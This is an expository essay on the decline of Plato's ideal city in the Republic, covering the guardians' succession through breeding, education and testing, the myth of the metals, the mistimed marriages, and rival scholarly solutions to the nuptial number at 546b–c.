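# The Decline of Plato's Ideal City: Failed Succession, the Four Lesser Regimes, and the Problem of Reproducing Wise Rule

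## The ideal city and how its rulers are meant to be replaced

The *Republic* is a dialogue in ten books, written by the Athenian philosopher Plato around 375 BC. Its speakers ask what justice is and whether a just person lives more happily than an unjust one. To find out, they design a city called Kallipolis ("beautiful city"), which is ruled by philosophers. In Books VIII and IX, they describe how even this city would fall, by stages, into tyranny. The decline starts when good rulers fail to leave equally good successors.

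Socrates, Plato's teacher, narrates the conversation, which takes place at a house in Piraeus, the port of Athens. In Book I he argues with several people, including Thrasymachus, who holds that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. From Book II onwards he talks mostly with Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus, who find his reply to Thrasymachus too easy and ask him to show that justice is good in itself, regardless of what a person gains or loses by it. Plato never speaks in the dialogue, though readers usually credit the main argument to him.

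Scholars cite the dialogue by the page numbers of a sixteenth-century edition by Henri Estienne, whose Latin name was Stephanus. The letters a to e mark sections of each page, so "415a" refers to the same lines in any modern edition or translation. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), added long footnotes that trace its cross-references, and several are relevant to succession.

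### Three classes and three parts of the soul

Socrates looks for justice in a city first because a city is bigger than a person, and he expects justice to be easier to see there. Kallipolis has three classes. The producers farm, make things and trade. The auxiliaries are soldiers who defend the city and enforce the rulers' decisions. The rulers take counsel for the city as a whole. Rulers and auxiliaries together are the guardians, who own no private property beyond necessities and have no private families. Socrates treats the guardians as a single class until 414b, where he reserves the full title of guardian for those who have passed certain tests and calls the younger ones helpers.

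Plato then explains where each virtue is found in the city. He argues that a city is wise through its rulers, the smallest class, because only they have knowledge about the city as a whole (428b–429a). It is brave through its soldiers. Courage here means "a kind of conservation", because the soldiers hold on, through pleasure, pain, fear and desire, to what the law has taught them about which things to fear. Socrates compares them to white wool that dyers prepare carefully so that the purple dye will not wash out (429d–430b). Moderation is the agreement of all the classes about who should rule. Justice, the remaining virtue, is each class doing its own work and not interfering with the work of the others.

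This definition applies to succession because it makes any city that puts the wrong people in office unjust, however well the rest of it runs. Socrates thinks a carpenter and a cobbler who swap tools do the city little harm, but a money-maker who forces his way into the soldiers' class, or a soldier into the rulers', ruins the city (434a–b). He had made a similar point earlier, when he said that sham cobblers are no great danger but sham guardians destroy the whole city (421a).

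Socrates next applies this result to the individual. Two things that share a name are alike in the respect that the name describes, so a just man should not differ from a just city with respect to justice (435a–b). The city is just because each of its three classes does its own work, so the soul should also have three parts. Scholars call this the city–soul analogy. Socrates treats it as something to check, and if justice in the individual turns out to be different, he will return to the city and test the account again (434e–435a).

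Socrates uses inner conflict to check whether the soul has the same three parts as the city. He holds that the same thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object, at the same time and in the same part of itself. Yet a thirsty man sometimes wants to drink and refuses to (439a–d). Appetite pulls him towards the drink, and a separate part, reason, holds him back. The third part is spirit, the source of anger, pride and the love of honour. Socrates separates it from appetite with the story of Leontius, who longs to look at some corpses and is furious with himself for it. Reason corresponds to the rulers, spirit to the auxiliaries and appetite to the producers. A person is just when reason rules with the support of spirit and appetite accepts its rule. Critics have found many faults in the analogy, but this simple version is enough to follow the story of the decline.

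### Succession in four steps

Socrates explains how the rulers replace themselves in separate passages across Books III, V and VII, and he revises the arrangements as he goes. In the order of a guardian's life, the stages are breeding, education, testing and appointment.

Plato argues for controlled human breeding by analogy with animals (458–461). Glaucon, who keeps hunting dogs and pedigree cocks, agrees that he breeds from the best of them and from those in their prime, and that the stock would otherwise degenerate. If the same is true of human beings, Socrates says, the city will need rulers of "the highest skill". They must bring the best men and the best women together as often as possible, and the worst as seldom as possible, and rear only the children of the best.

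The rulers do this by holding festivals, with sacrifices and wedding hymns, where they pair brides with bridegrooms. They decide how many marriages to allow, so that the population stays roughly level after losses to war and disease. They match the couples by lot but secretly rig the draw, so that an inferior man will blame his luck and not them. Young men who fight well get more frequent chances to sleep with women, ostensibly as a prize but also so that they father more children. Only the rulers may know the scheme, because the guardians would otherwise quarrel over it. Women bear children for the city from twenty to forty, and men father them from the time they pass their peak as runners until fifty-five. Officials take the newborns to nurses in a separate quarter and make sure that no mother recognises her own child. They "dispose of in secret" the children of inferior parents and any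 child with a defect, though Shorey's note records that scholars disagree about whether this means leaving them to die. The quality of the next generation therefore depends, at this first step, on the judgement of the current rulers.

Education begins with music, which includes poetry, song and story, and with gymnastics. Plato has Socrates claim that both exist chiefly for the soul, contrary to the common view that music trains the soul and gymnastics the body (410b–412a). People who only exercise become savage and hard. People who devote themselves to music at first soften like heated iron and become useful, but if they never stop, they melt away and become feeble soldiers. A guardian has to be both spirited and gentle, and the two trainings together bring these qualities into harmony. A child with the right musical training will hate what is ugly before he can understand the reason, and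 will welcome the reason when it comes (402a).

In Book VII Socrates adds a long higher education for future rulers, first in mathematics and then in dialectic. Dialectic is the practice of learning, through question and answer, to give an account of what each thing is, and finally of the good itself. Plato gives the following timetable (536d–540b).

| Age | Stage |
|---|---|
| Childhood | Music, gymnastics, arithmetic and geometry, with the studies taught as play; children also ride out to watch battles where it is safe |
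| Two or three years before 20 | Compulsory physical training, which leaves no energy for study |
| 20 | First selection; those chosen gather their separate studies into one connected survey |
| 30 | Second selection, followed by five years of dialectic |
| 35 | Fifteen years of military command and other offices |
| 50 | Those who have passed every test come to know the good, and from then on take turns at ruling |

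Dialectic comes so late because Socrates thinks it dangerous. He imagines a boy who grows up in a rich family among flatterers and discovers as a man that his supposed parents are not his own. Unless his nature is exceptionally good, the boy will probably stop honouring them and start listening to the flatterers. Similarly, a young man who has learned from the law what is honourable, and is then refuted in argument, loses respect for his old convictions before he has found the true ones, and he follows his desires (537e–539a). Boys who have just learned to refute people also treat it as a sport. They refute everyone, others refute them, and they end up believing nothing.

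The tests begin in Book III, well before any mention of dialectic. The rulers must be the best of the older guardians, meaning those who identify the city's good with their own (412c–e). Plato wants to test whether a candidate keeps the conviction that he must always do what is best for the city. Socrates says that people give up false beliefs willingly, when they learn better, but lose true ones against their will in three ways: argument or the passage of time steals a belief without their noticing, pain and grief force it out of them, and pleasure and fear bewitch them. Candidates therefore face a trial for each danger. They are given tasks in which they could easily forget the principle or be talked out of it, then hard labour and competition, then sudden frights and temptations, much as trainers lead colts up to noise to see whether they shy (413c–e). The trials run from childhood into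 adult life, and only someone who comes through all of them unspoiled may rule.

The Book VII timetable keeps these trials and adds intellectual ones. At thirty the examiners look for people who can see how different subjects connect, and during the fifteen years in office they watch again for anyone who wavers. Socrates also warns that the examiners need knowledge themselves, because a city or person that cannot tell true-born natures from base-born ones will unknowingly take on cripples and bastards, in his metaphor, as rulers or friends (536a).

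Those who survive the selection are appointed at fifty. They look upon the good and use it as a pattern for ordering the city, its citizens and themselves. They spend most of their time on philosophy, and each governs in turn, treating rule as a necessity and not as something fine. Women with the right nature rule on the same terms. Rulers are not elected. When each generation has educated others "like themselves" to take over as guardians, its members depart for the Islands of the Blest, and the city honours them with monuments and sacrifices (540a–c). Shorey notes how much Plato is claiming in this line, since in other dialogues Plato has Socrates remark that the statesmen of Athens could not train their successors.

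### The myth of the metals

Breeding will sometimes go wrong, and Socrates plans for that in Book III with a story he openly calls a "noble" lie (414b–415d). He wants the rulers themselves to believe it if possible, and the rest of the city in any case. According to the story, the citizens only dreamed their upbringing while the earth was forming them, along with their weapons and equipment. The earth then gave birth to them, so they must defend the land as their mother and treat one another as brothers. The god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the auxiliaries, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen.

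In Plato's myth, parents mostly have children of their own metal, but a golden father may have a silver son, and gold may appear in any family. The god's first command to the rulers is therefore to watch the mixture of metals in children's souls more closely than anything else. If their own sons have brass or iron in them, the rulers must show no pity and send them down among the craftsmen and farmers. A producer's child who shows gold or silver must move up to the guardians or the auxiliaries. The rulers are to justify this with an oracle that the city will be overthrown when a man of iron or brass becomes its guardian (415c).

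The classes are thus not castes, though as Shorey says they will generally breed true. Socrates returns to the rule about promotion and demotion at 423c–d and calls it easy, with obvious irony. Shorey cites the passage of the *Politics* where Aristotle objects that moving people between classes will be troublesome. The myth also gives the rulers no way to see the metal in a child, so they can judge only by what they observe in lessons and trials. If they misjudge a child, the rule cannot correct the mistake, because they apply it themselves.

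Glaucon doubts that the first generation will ever believe the story, but he thinks their sons and later descendants might. The oracle is part of the fiction, but Socrates takes the danger it describes seriously in his own voice when he discusses sham guardians and soldiers who become rulers. He returns to the metals in Book VIII when he explains how the city begins to fail.

### What Plato hopes for

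At 424a Socrates says that a city that starts well goes on "as it were in a cycle of growth". Good education produces good natures, and these natures, when they receive the same education in turn, become better than the people before them. They also have better children, as happens with animals. Shorey takes the cycle to mean just this cumulative effect, in which education improves nature and nature improves what education can do. This claim is stronger than the one at 540b, where the successors only have to be like their teachers.

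This depends on the education staying the same, so Plato warns that the overseers must resist any innovation in music or gymnastics. The damage starts unnoticed, because a new style of music seems to be only play. But it gradually settles into people's characters and habits, spreads to their business dealings, and finally undermines the laws and the constitution (424b–e). Decline can presumably compound just as improvement can, so small early changes worry Socrates more than large late ones.

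The rulers must do more than repeat the lessons. At 497c–d Plato has Socrates add that the city must always contain some element with "the same conception of its constitution" that the lawgiver had when he framed its laws. Socrates says that he mentioned this before but did not explain it, for fear of objections. Shorey refers the remark to 412a, where Socrates and Glaucon agree that the constitution will not survive without a permanent overseer. The auxiliaries can do their work with firmly fixed beliefs, but someone above them has to know why the laws are as they are. That knowledge comes through philosophy. Socrates has just admitted that it is hard for a city to take up philosophy without being ruined by it, and his answer is to start dialectic late. The rulers therefore have to pass on understanding as well as character, and that understanding takes fifty years to form.

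### Why the decline is told

By the end of Book IV Socrates has described the good city and the good person, and he is about to turn to the bad ones when Polemarchus and Adeimantus interrupt him. They want to hear more about the sharing of wives and children, and the digression fills Books V to VII. At the start of Book VIII Glaucon reminds him that he had said four faulty regimes were worth examining, along with the type of person who matches each, to decide whether the best person is the happiest and the worst the most wretched (544a).

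The four in Plato's list are the constitution of Crete and Sparta, which most people praise, then oligarchy, democracy and tyranny. Socrates knows of others, such as hereditary principalities and kingships that men buy, but he treats them as intermediate cases. He has no ready name for the Spartan type, so he proposes "timocracy", the rule of honour (545b). He ties each regime to a character because he thinks constitutions come from the characters of the citizens, which tip the scales and draw everything else after them, and not "from the proverbial oak or rock" (544d–e). He therefore concludes that there are five kinds of soul, one for each of the four regimes and one for the good city.

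Socrates now returns to Thrasymachus's claim in Book I that injustice is more advantageous than justice. He wants to compare the happiness of the most unjust man with that of the most just, so that he and his friends can decide whether to follow Thrasymachus or the argument they have been making (545a–b). As he has done throughout, he will look at cities before individuals, because character is easier to see in a city. He therefore begins with how a timocracy could arise out of Kallipolis.

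## How the first unworthy rulers come to power

Socrates starts from the general rule that revolution always begins in the ruling class, when its members fall out with one another. As long as they agree, however few they are, the constitution cannot change (545d). Plato gives no argument for the rule here. Socrates puts it as a question, and Glaucon agrees at once. Shorey points to the same idea at 465b and in the *Laws*, a later dialogue (683e), so Plato seems to have held it firmly. Aristotle may have accepted only part of it. Shorey quotes his remark that a united oligarchy does not easily collapse from within, which allows for other causes of collapse.

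Under this rule, the producers cannot start the decline of Kallipolis while the guardians remain united, so Socrates must explain how the rulers and auxiliaries come to quarrel. In a parody of the opening of the *Iliad*, he asks the Muses, the goddesses of poetry and song, to say how faction first arose. He warns that they will speak in a lofty, tragic style while teasing their listeners like children (545d–e). LibreTexts' *The Fall of the Aristocratic City*, a short commentary for students, treats most of the mathematics that follows as a joke but the underlying problem as serious. That seems right, because Glaucon approves the Muses' answer and the rest of Book VIII starts from the regime they describe.

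### The mistimed marriages

According to the Muses, everything that comes into being must perish, even a city as stable as Kallipolis (546a). Plants and animals have seasons of fertility and barrenness, short for short-lived creatures and long for long-lived ones. Humans have them too, so the rulers must hold the marriage festivals at the right time. They try to work out this time by reasoning combined with sense perception, but despite their wisdom they will one day get it wrong, because it depends on a number that they fail to find. They will then pair brides and bridegrooms out of season, and the children will be neither well-born nor fortunate (546b–d).

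Nobody has acted badly so far. The rulers are wise, want good heirs and follow the procedure Socrates gave them. In *Plato's Republic*, an introduction to the dialogue, McAleer (2020) says that the mistake is not really their fault and that the bad births go unnoticed, though Plato does not say at this point whether anyone notices. The trials that run from childhood ought to reveal weak candidates, but they would not show that this weakness came from the date of a festival decades earlier.

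The older generation then puts the best of these children in office, although even they are unworthy (546d). In Book III, Plato made the tests pass or fail, but he did not say what the city should do if everyone fails. Unworthy people may now get through because the tests have stopped working, or because the tests still work but no one in this generation is good enough. The wording favours the second explanation, since the elders do pick out the best, and Socrates mentions bad testing only later.

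Suppose the office requires a score of 80 out of 100 and the city needs ten new rulers. In a normal generation, more than ten candidates score above 80. In the mistimed generation, the highest score is 70. Even if the examiners mark every candidate correctly, they will still appoint ten people below the required level, because testing only ranks the candidates and the dying rulers must be replaced.

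The myth of the metals allows for gold in a producer's family, so the elders could look there for better candidates, though Socrates does not mention this in Book VIII. Children mostly take after their parents, so the elders would find few, and perhaps not enough to fill the offices. LibreTexts contrasts Kallipolis with the United States, where the constitution divides power and requires frequent elections because people expect the wrong leaders to gain office sooner or later. Kallipolis has no such safeguards. It relies on good rulers to choose good successors, which fails when there are none to choose.

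### How the rulers lose the ability to test

The Muses complain that the heirs, once in office, begin to neglect them, paying too little attention to music and then to gymnastics. The young grow up less cultured, so the rulers who come from among them are not very good at testing the metals in children's souls (546d–e).

The heirs presumably had a good education, because the wise rulers were still in charge of it, but they had poor natures. The children they bring up have poor training as well, and the testing fails only at this stage. Fossati, in *Injustice and instability in Plato's Republic*, describes this as the reversal of the cycle of growth at 424a, in which good education and good natures improve each other. Guardians with poor natures neglect education, so the next generation is worse and less careful about whom it admits to its class. It admits more unsuitable people, who lower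 the standard of education further.

The first unworthy rulers neglect music before anything else, and this order matters. In Book III, Socrates says that someone with a proper musical education is the quickest to notice when a thing is badly made or has grown badly (401e). This education also teaches people to recognise courage, moderation, generosity and their opposites wherever they appear, in small matters as well as great ones. Socrates compares this to reading, which people have not mastered until they can pick out the same few letters in every word (402a–c). Examiners need this skill when they watch a candidate over many years. Rulers who never acquired it will misjudge candidates and fail to see that their own schooling was poor.

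A discussion of judges in the same book suggests how such people could judge character badly and still trust their own judgment. Plato describes a cunning man who has done many wrongs and judges others by the patterns in his own soul (409c–d). He seems clever among people like himself but is stupidly suspicious of good people, because he has no pattern of a sound character to compare them with. Since he meets bad people more often than good ones, he seems wise to himself and to others. Socrates does not apply the passage to the badly educated rulers of Book VIII, who are not criminals.

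Book VIII has no dates, but the timetable in Book VII gives a rough idea of the pace. Rulers take office at fifty, so the heirs are appointed about fifty years after the mistimed marriages, and the people they educate take over roughly fifty years after that. For the first fifty years, the rulers can recognise a weak candidate but have no better one to appoint. By the end of the century, the rulers can no longer reliably tell a weak candidate from a strong one.

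The neglect of gymnastics is harder to understand, because the resulting timocracy prefers gymnastics to music (548b–c). One possible explanation comes from Book III, where Plato wants guardians to exercise for the sake of the spirited part of the soul, and not merely for strength as ordinary athletes do (410b). Later guardians could keep exercising but forget this purpose, though Socrates does not say so.

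### The guardians divide

When the testing fails, iron mixes with silver and bronze with gold (547a). Fossati takes this to mean that people with iron and bronze natures enter the guardian class and grow in number, while those with gold and silver natures become fewer. McAleer writes instead of golden souls infected with bronze and iron. Both readings have support in the text. Socrates describes two opposed groups (547b), but he later says the clever men of the new regime are no longer simple and are "of mixed strain" (547e). A mixed class would probably produce mixed souls anyway, because the festivals pair guardians with guardians.

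The mixture makes the guardians unlike one another, and the Muses hold that such differences always lead to war and enmity. The iron and bronze group wants to make money and own land, houses, gold and silver. The gold and silver group does not need money, because its members are rich in their souls, and it tries to lead the others back to virtue and the old constitution (547b). The ruling class is now divided, which the rule at 545d requires for a constitution to change. The oracle in the noble lie has also come true, since people of iron and bronze are now guardians of a city that is losing its constitution.

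After a struggle, the two groups compromise. They divide the land and houses among themselves as private property. They enslave the producers, whom they had protected as free men and friends, and hold them as perioeci and serfs. Shorey notes the allusion to Sparta, where the perioeci were free people of the surrounding towns who had no say in its government. The guardians then devote themselves to war and to keeping watch over the people they have enslaved (547b–c). Glaucon agrees that this is where the change to timocracy begins.

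In Fossati's reading, the money-loving guardians get private property and a subject population, while the others ensure that the ruling class still has to defend the city. This is plausible, though Plato lists the terms of the bargain together and does not say who asked for what. Either way, the gold and silver guardians agree to the enslavement. They wanted to restore the old constitution, but they help destroy the freedom it assigned them to protect. Socrates does not explain why they give in.

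Socrates had warned of this outcome in Book III, where he compared bad auxiliaries to sheepdogs that attack the flock like wolves (416a). Plato's main safeguard against it is education, though Socrates declines to affirm Glaucon's claim that the guardians have surely had a good one. The second is a ban on private property. Socrates says that guardians who acquire land, houses and money will turn from helpers into masters and fear their fellow citizens more than foreign enemies (417a–b). In Book VIII the guardians lose the education first and then abandon the ban.

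The compromise stops the quarrel without restoring unity. As Fossati points out, the guardians of Kallipolis had called the same people and things "mine", and so rejoiced and grieved together (462a–464d). Private houses give each of them a separate family and separate interests. In *El mal que siempre vuelve*, a study of Plato's philosophy of history, Ramón Cámara (2026) adds that the classes no longer cooperate, so only force holds the city together. The producers suffer most from the change, though they did nothing to cause it.

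### Error, ability and motive

The story contains three different failures. First, the wise rulers make an honest error about the right season for conceiving children. Ability then declines in two stages, because the heirs have poorer natures and their successors also have a poorer education. A corrupt motive appears openly only at 547b, when some of the guardians want wealth for themselves.

Ramón Cámara gives greed a larger role. She admits that the passage is obscure, but she takes its underlying idea to be that greed breaks up the ruling class from within and so changes the regime. In her summary, the mistimed children neglect education and also long to be rich. Plato mentions that longing only later, after another generation has grown up and the metals have mixed. McAleer keeps closer to this order when he says that the guardians with mixed souls begin to see a gap between the city's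 good and their own, and come to expect that ruling should pay. So greed splits the guardians, but it does not explain how greedy people became guardians.

The neglect of music is the hardest step to classify. It could be a failure of judgement, if the heirs do not understand what music is for. It could also be the start of a change in motive. When Socrates explains how timocracy decays, he says that people practise what they honour and neglect what they do not (551a, quoted by Ramón Cámara). If that applies here, the heirs already honour music less than they should, though nothing suggests that they expect to gain by neglecting it. They may not have chosen this change, since Socrates warned when he set out the trials that true beliefs can slip away with time (413a–b). For Plato, the two explanations are closely related, because a person whose reason is weak will also want the wrong things.

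Most of the safeguards in Kallipolis protect the rulers' motives. The ban on property removes a temptation, and the trials test a candidate's devotion to the city. Neither can correct a mistake about the marriage season, which even a ruler who passed every trial could make.

### Whether Kallipolis produces its own destroyers

In his lecture notes for a course at Pomona College, Michael Green says that Kallipolis falls apart because people make mistakes, not because it contains the seeds of its own destruction. He says the cities that follow it are structured in ways that produce people with both the motive and the means to destroy them.

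The decay of timocracy fits this description well. In the passage that Ramón Cámara quotes, each ruler's private store of gold ruins the regime (550d–551b). The rulers find new ways to spend, bend the laws to allow it, and watch and imitate one another until wealth becomes the qualification for office. McAleer explains that they were already competing for honour and now compete for money. They destroy timocracy by continuing the competition it had encouraged. Similarly, an oligarchy lets people buy and sell without limit, which helps create the poor who later overthrow it.

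The text supports Green on motive, because Kallipolis does not honour wealth and no one becomes greedy by living as its laws require. But Green attributes the city's fall to a fact about human beings, whereas the Muses' premise covers everything that comes into being.

His contrast works less well for the means of destruction. Kallipolis falls to its own guardians, whom it armed, trained and put in office. One small group controls breeding, education, testing and appointment, so an error in breeding affects the other three, and nobody outside the group has authority to correct it. The error occurs in the breeding programme, which Socrates introduced to keep the guardians good. According to the myth of the metals, iron and bronze natures can also appear in any guardian's family. The city does not create the desire for wealth that destroys it, but it relies entirely on good selection to keep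 people with that desire out of power.

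## The nuptial number and why wise rulers miss it

Plato describes the number behind the mistimed marriages in a single long sentence of the Muses' speech (546b–c), which Cicero already mentions as a byword for obscurity. Allen (1994), in *Nuptial Arithmetic*, a study of a Renaissance commentary on the passage, reports that Friedrich Schleiermacher broke off his German translation of Plato for twelve years because he could not make sense of the sentence. Victor Cousin and Francis Cornford left it out of their translations. Cousin still thought the sentence must be intelligible, because later Greek philosophers quoted it and argued with it without seeming puzzled. Plato calls the number "geometrical", but later writers such as Plutarch and Iamblichus treated it as a "nuptial" number because it determines whether marriages produce good children.

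Scholars have reached what Allen calls a "shaky consensus" that the nuptial number is 12,960,000. Its value matters less to the story of the decline than the kind of mistake the rulers make. But the two are connected, because a number that measures human lifetimes would require something different of the rulers than one that measures the cycles of the universe.

### The sentence, clause by clause

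After their remarks on the fertile seasons of plants and animals, the Muses describe the human cycle, roughly as follows:

- A divine creature that has come into being has a period that a perfect number contains.
- The human number is the first in which "root and square increases", with three intervals and four terms, make all things agreeable and rational in relation to one another. The elements of these increases make like and unlike, and they wax and wane.
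- Among these elements, the ratio of four to three, married with five and "thrice increased", gives two harmonies.
- One harmony is a square, so many times a hundred.
- The other is equal in length one way but oblong. It consists of a hundred squares of the "rational diameter" of five, each less one (or of the irrational diameter, each less two), and a hundred cubes of three.
- This whole geometrical number controls better and worse births.

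Most readers take the divine creature to be the universe. Plato does not say what its perfect number is. Greek mathematicians called a number perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3, and Theon of Smyrna, an ancient writer on Plato's mathematics, took the divine creature's number to be six. Allen warns against confusing this number with the human one, or either with the "great year", the time the stars and planets take to return to their starting positions.

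The oblong is the easiest place to begin because its description gives definite quantities. A "diameter" here is the diagonal of a square. A square with sides of 5 has a diagonal of √(25 + 25), or √50, which is about 7.07 and cannot be written as a ratio of whole numbers. The "rational diameter" of five is the nearest whole number, 7. Its square is 49, and 49 less one is 48. The square of the true diagonal is 50, and 50 less two is also 48. One side of the oblong is a hundred times 48, or 4,800. The other is a hundred times the cube of three, or 2,700.

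Greek mathematicians had a rule for finding such whole-number neighbours. Marongiu (2022), in *Plato's 'nuptial' number and the decline of Kallipolis*, draws the evidence from Proclus, a fifth-century AD Neoplatonist philosopher who wrote a commentary on the *Republic*. The rule starts with a side and a diagonal of 1. Each new side is the old side plus the old diagonal, and each new diagonal is the old diagonal plus twice the old side. This gives 2 and 3, then 5 and 7. The square of the approximate diagonal always differs by one from the square of the true diagonal (9 against 8, 49 against 50), which explains why Plato subtracts one in the first case and two in the second.

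So the sentence contains the numbers 4,800 and 2,700. The Greek has no word for "side" here, although translators often call these numbers the "sides" of the oblong. Plato also does not say how to combine them. The best-known solution multiplies them, and its main rival adds them.

### Adam's solution

James Adam, a Cambridge classicist, published his solution in 1891. After a decade of criticism, Adam (1902) restated it with some changes in *The Arithmetical Solution of Plato's Number*. He argues that a "root and square increase" is a root multiplied by its square, which gives a cube. The three intervals are then the three dimensions of a solid body, and the four terms are the points that bound them. As evidence, he cites later Greek writers on arithmetic, who describe solids in very similar words.

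The numbers to cube are 3, 4 and 5. Plato names only the first two as elements, so the 5 is Adam's inference. It is a reasonable one, because 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of the simplest right-angled triangle in whole numbers, and several ancient authors connect that triangle with this passage. Plutarch even explains the marriage by it, making the side of three the male, the side of four the female and the side of five their child. Adam's first result is therefore

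3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 27 + 64 + 125 = 216.

Adam takes 216 to be the number of days a child spends in the womb. Aristides Quintilianus, an ancient writer on music, had noted that this is close to the term of a baby born at seven months. Adam also appeals to Aristotle, who paraphrases part of the passage while criticising it in the *Politics*, and speaks of the number of the figure becoming "solid". The triangle's area is 6, and 6 cubed is again 216.

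The second calculation starts from the same three numbers. Adam takes "married" to mean multiplied, since the Pythagoreans called 6 "marriage" as the product of 2 and 3, their first female and first male numbers. Then 3 × 4 × 5 is 60, and "thrice increased" means multiplied by 60 three more times:

60 → 3,600 → 216,000 → 12,960,000.

The two harmonies are two ways of laying out this total, as a square of 3,600 × 3,600 and as an oblong of 4,800 × 2,700. The agreement looks impressive because Adam reaches 12,960,000 from the triangle without using the diagonal of five.

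Adam's critics mostly attacked the steps of his calculation. D. B. Monro objected that a Greek would have called the third term of the series its third increase, which would stop the calculation at 216,000. Adam replied that 60 is the thing increased, not one of its own increases. He is right about the counting, but he concedes that Plato twice uses "third increase" for the third dimension, which would suggest a cube rather than a fourth power. In *The Number of Plato*, a review of Adam's 1891 book, Monro (1892) also pointed out that 36 times a hundred is only 3,600, which is the side of Adam's square, while the Greek suggests the square itself.

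In *From Thales to Euclid*, Heath (1921) agrees that "thrice increased" can hardly mean a fourth power. He prefers Friedrich Hultsch's derivation, which adds 3, 4 and 5 to get 12, multiplies by 3 to get 36, and then multiplies by 100 to get 3,600, the side of the same square that Adam found. Scholars can thus accept Adam's total while rejecting his derivation, which is a reason for caution about the total.

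It is also hard to see how these numbers would help a ruler plan a wedding. Knowing how long a pregnancy lasts does not tell a ruler when it should begin. The larger number, 12,960,000, is the number of days in 36,000 years of 360 days. Allen gives 36,000 years as the great year of the Ptolemaic and Neoplatonic traditions. A period that long seems to belong to the universe, for which the Muses have already mentioned a separate number.

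### Ten thousand days and seven and a half thousand

Marongiu sets out a second solution, which follows Proclus. It takes the "four terms" to be four numbers in a row and the "three intervals" to be the gaps between them. Multiply threes and fours together, three at a time, and the results are

3×3×3 = 27, 3×3×4 = 36, 3×4×4 = 48, 4×4×4 = 64.

The ratio of each number to the next is three to four, so they are all "rational" in relation to one another. The numbers 27 and 64 are "like", because their factors are equal, while 36 and 48 are "unlike". Proclus applies "waxing" to a number such as 36, whose different factor is larger than the two equal ones, and "waning" to one such as 48, whose different factor is smaller. On this reading, "thrice increased" means only that the numbers have three factors, as solids have three dimensions. This suits Aristotle's word "solid" at least as well as Adam's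 reading does.

Next, add the terms in alternate pairs. The second and fourth, 36 and 64, make 100, and the first and third, 27 and 48, make 75. Multiplying each by a hundred gives the two harmonies:

100 × 100 = 10,000 and 75 × 100 = 7,500.

The first number, 10,000, is a square. The second, 7,500, is an oblong made by adding 4,800 and 2,700. The two shapes share a side of 100, so the oblong is "equal in length one way", whereas Adam's oblong of 4,800 by 2,700 has no side in common with his square, whose sides are 3,600. The ratio of 10,000 to 7,500 is four to three, which Plato says produces the harmonies.

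This series also explains why Adam's multiplication works. Since 27, 36 and 48 increase by a constant ratio, 27 × 48 must equal 36 × 36. Multiplying both sides by 100 × 100 gives Adam's equation. Anyone who used these terms would get two equal harmonies, so the match is weaker evidence for 12,960,000 than it first appears.

The other difference is the unit. McNamee (2001), in *A Plato Papyrus with Shorthand Marginalia*, deciphered an unknown reader's notes beside this sentence in a copy from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt. Its first editors dated both text and notes to the late second century AD. The reader mixed ordinary script, shorthand and accountants' symbols. One sign that earlier scholars had taken for shorthand turned out to be the standard symbol for "years" in Egyptian documents. With that sign read correctly, the last note gives 7,500 days, or 20 years "for the female". McNamee and Michael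 Jacovides re-edited the notes in 2003, and Marongiu refers to that edition for a diagram of the square and the oblong side by side.

The reading in days is therefore more than two centuries older than Proclus, though more than five centuries later than Plato. 10,000 days is about 27.4 years, and 7,500 days is about 20.5 years. Marongiu compares these periods with the breeding ages in Book V, using a table by the Plato scholar Konrad Gaiser in which 10,000 days is the male cycle and 7,500 the female. The second cycle of each sex roughly matches the ages at which Socrates lets guardians have children.

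| | Second cycle, in years of age | Breeding ages in Book V |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 27.4 to 54.8 | About 25 to 55 |
| Women | 20.5 to 41.1 | 20 to 40 |

Socrates gives no starting age for men, but he says that their prime lasts about thirty years (460e), which puts the start at about 25. The cycle differs from that by more than two years, but the other three figures agree within about a year.

This reading seems the better solution because it connects the number with marriage more closely than anything in Adam's account does. But Plato never mentions days, never tells anyone to add alternate terms, and speaks of one "whole" number where this reading produces two. The reading also makes the rulers' mistake harder to understand. If the number only fixed the limits of the childbearing years, the rulers would already have those limits in law and could apply them by keeping a list of birthdays.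 They would need the number for something more precise, such as the right season within those years, and neither solution explains how to get a date from the number.

### Whether Plato hid a number at all

Some scholars think the search for the number is a mistake. Ehrhardt (1986), in *The word of the Muses (Plato, Rep. 8.546)*, traces it to Proclus and the Neoplatonists, who expected to find secrets in old books, and to Renaissance readers interested in astrology. Ehrhardt says those who tried again around 1900 must have thought Plato "a mystery-monger". Ehrhardt objects that the usual solution treats the sentence as though it belonged in the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the making of the universe, and that scholars read the text with an answer already in mind. Ehrhardt quotes a standard handbook that reports wide agreement on 12,960,000 but complete disagreement on how to reach it.

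This second objection fits the history of Adam's solution well. Blaming Proclus is less fair, since the Oxyrhynchus reader was turning the sentence into numbers long before him. The same article also offers a mathematician's translation meant to fit the context, so Ehrhardt does not dismiss the sentence as nonsense.

The main evidence that Plato is joking is Socrates' warning that the Muses will tease their listeners while seeming to be serious. The arithmetic fits that description, since nobody who only wanted to communicate the number 48 would derive it from the diagonal of a square and then give a second derivation from the same diagonal. After the speech, Glaucon accepts it without asking what the number is, and Socrates says the Muses must be right because they are Muses (547a).

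The joke probably applies to the style and not to every claim. The calculation of 48 comes out correctly both ways, which would be unlikely if the passage were pure nonsense, so Plato seems to have had at least 4,800 and 2,700 in mind. Glaucon's reaction suggests that a listener can follow the argument without working out the total. The listener does need to understand that human fertility has its own complicated order and that the rulers will at some point fail to follow it.

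### Calculation with perception

The rulers look for the right times by "calculation together with sense perception" (546b). Their training in mathematics and dialectic has prepared them well for calculation and leads to knowledge of things that never change, but conceptions and births are not such things. Marongiu compares a passage of the *Timaeus* (27d–28a) that distinguishes what always is, grasped by understanding and a reasoned account, from what comes into being and passes away, grasped only by opinion and perception. Plato makes the same point in Book VIII when he writes that the rulers will hit on the fertile times "none the more" for being wise.

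Plato does elsewhere expect philosophy to improve a ruler's judgement of the visible world. In the allegory of the cave, Socrates tells the philosophers that once they return from the sunlight and grow used to the dark, they will see far better than the people who never left (520c). But the images they will recognise there are of the fine, the just and the good. A ruler who knows what justice is can use that knowledge to judge a law, but it is hard to see how knowing the good would tell him in which month a particular couple should marry.

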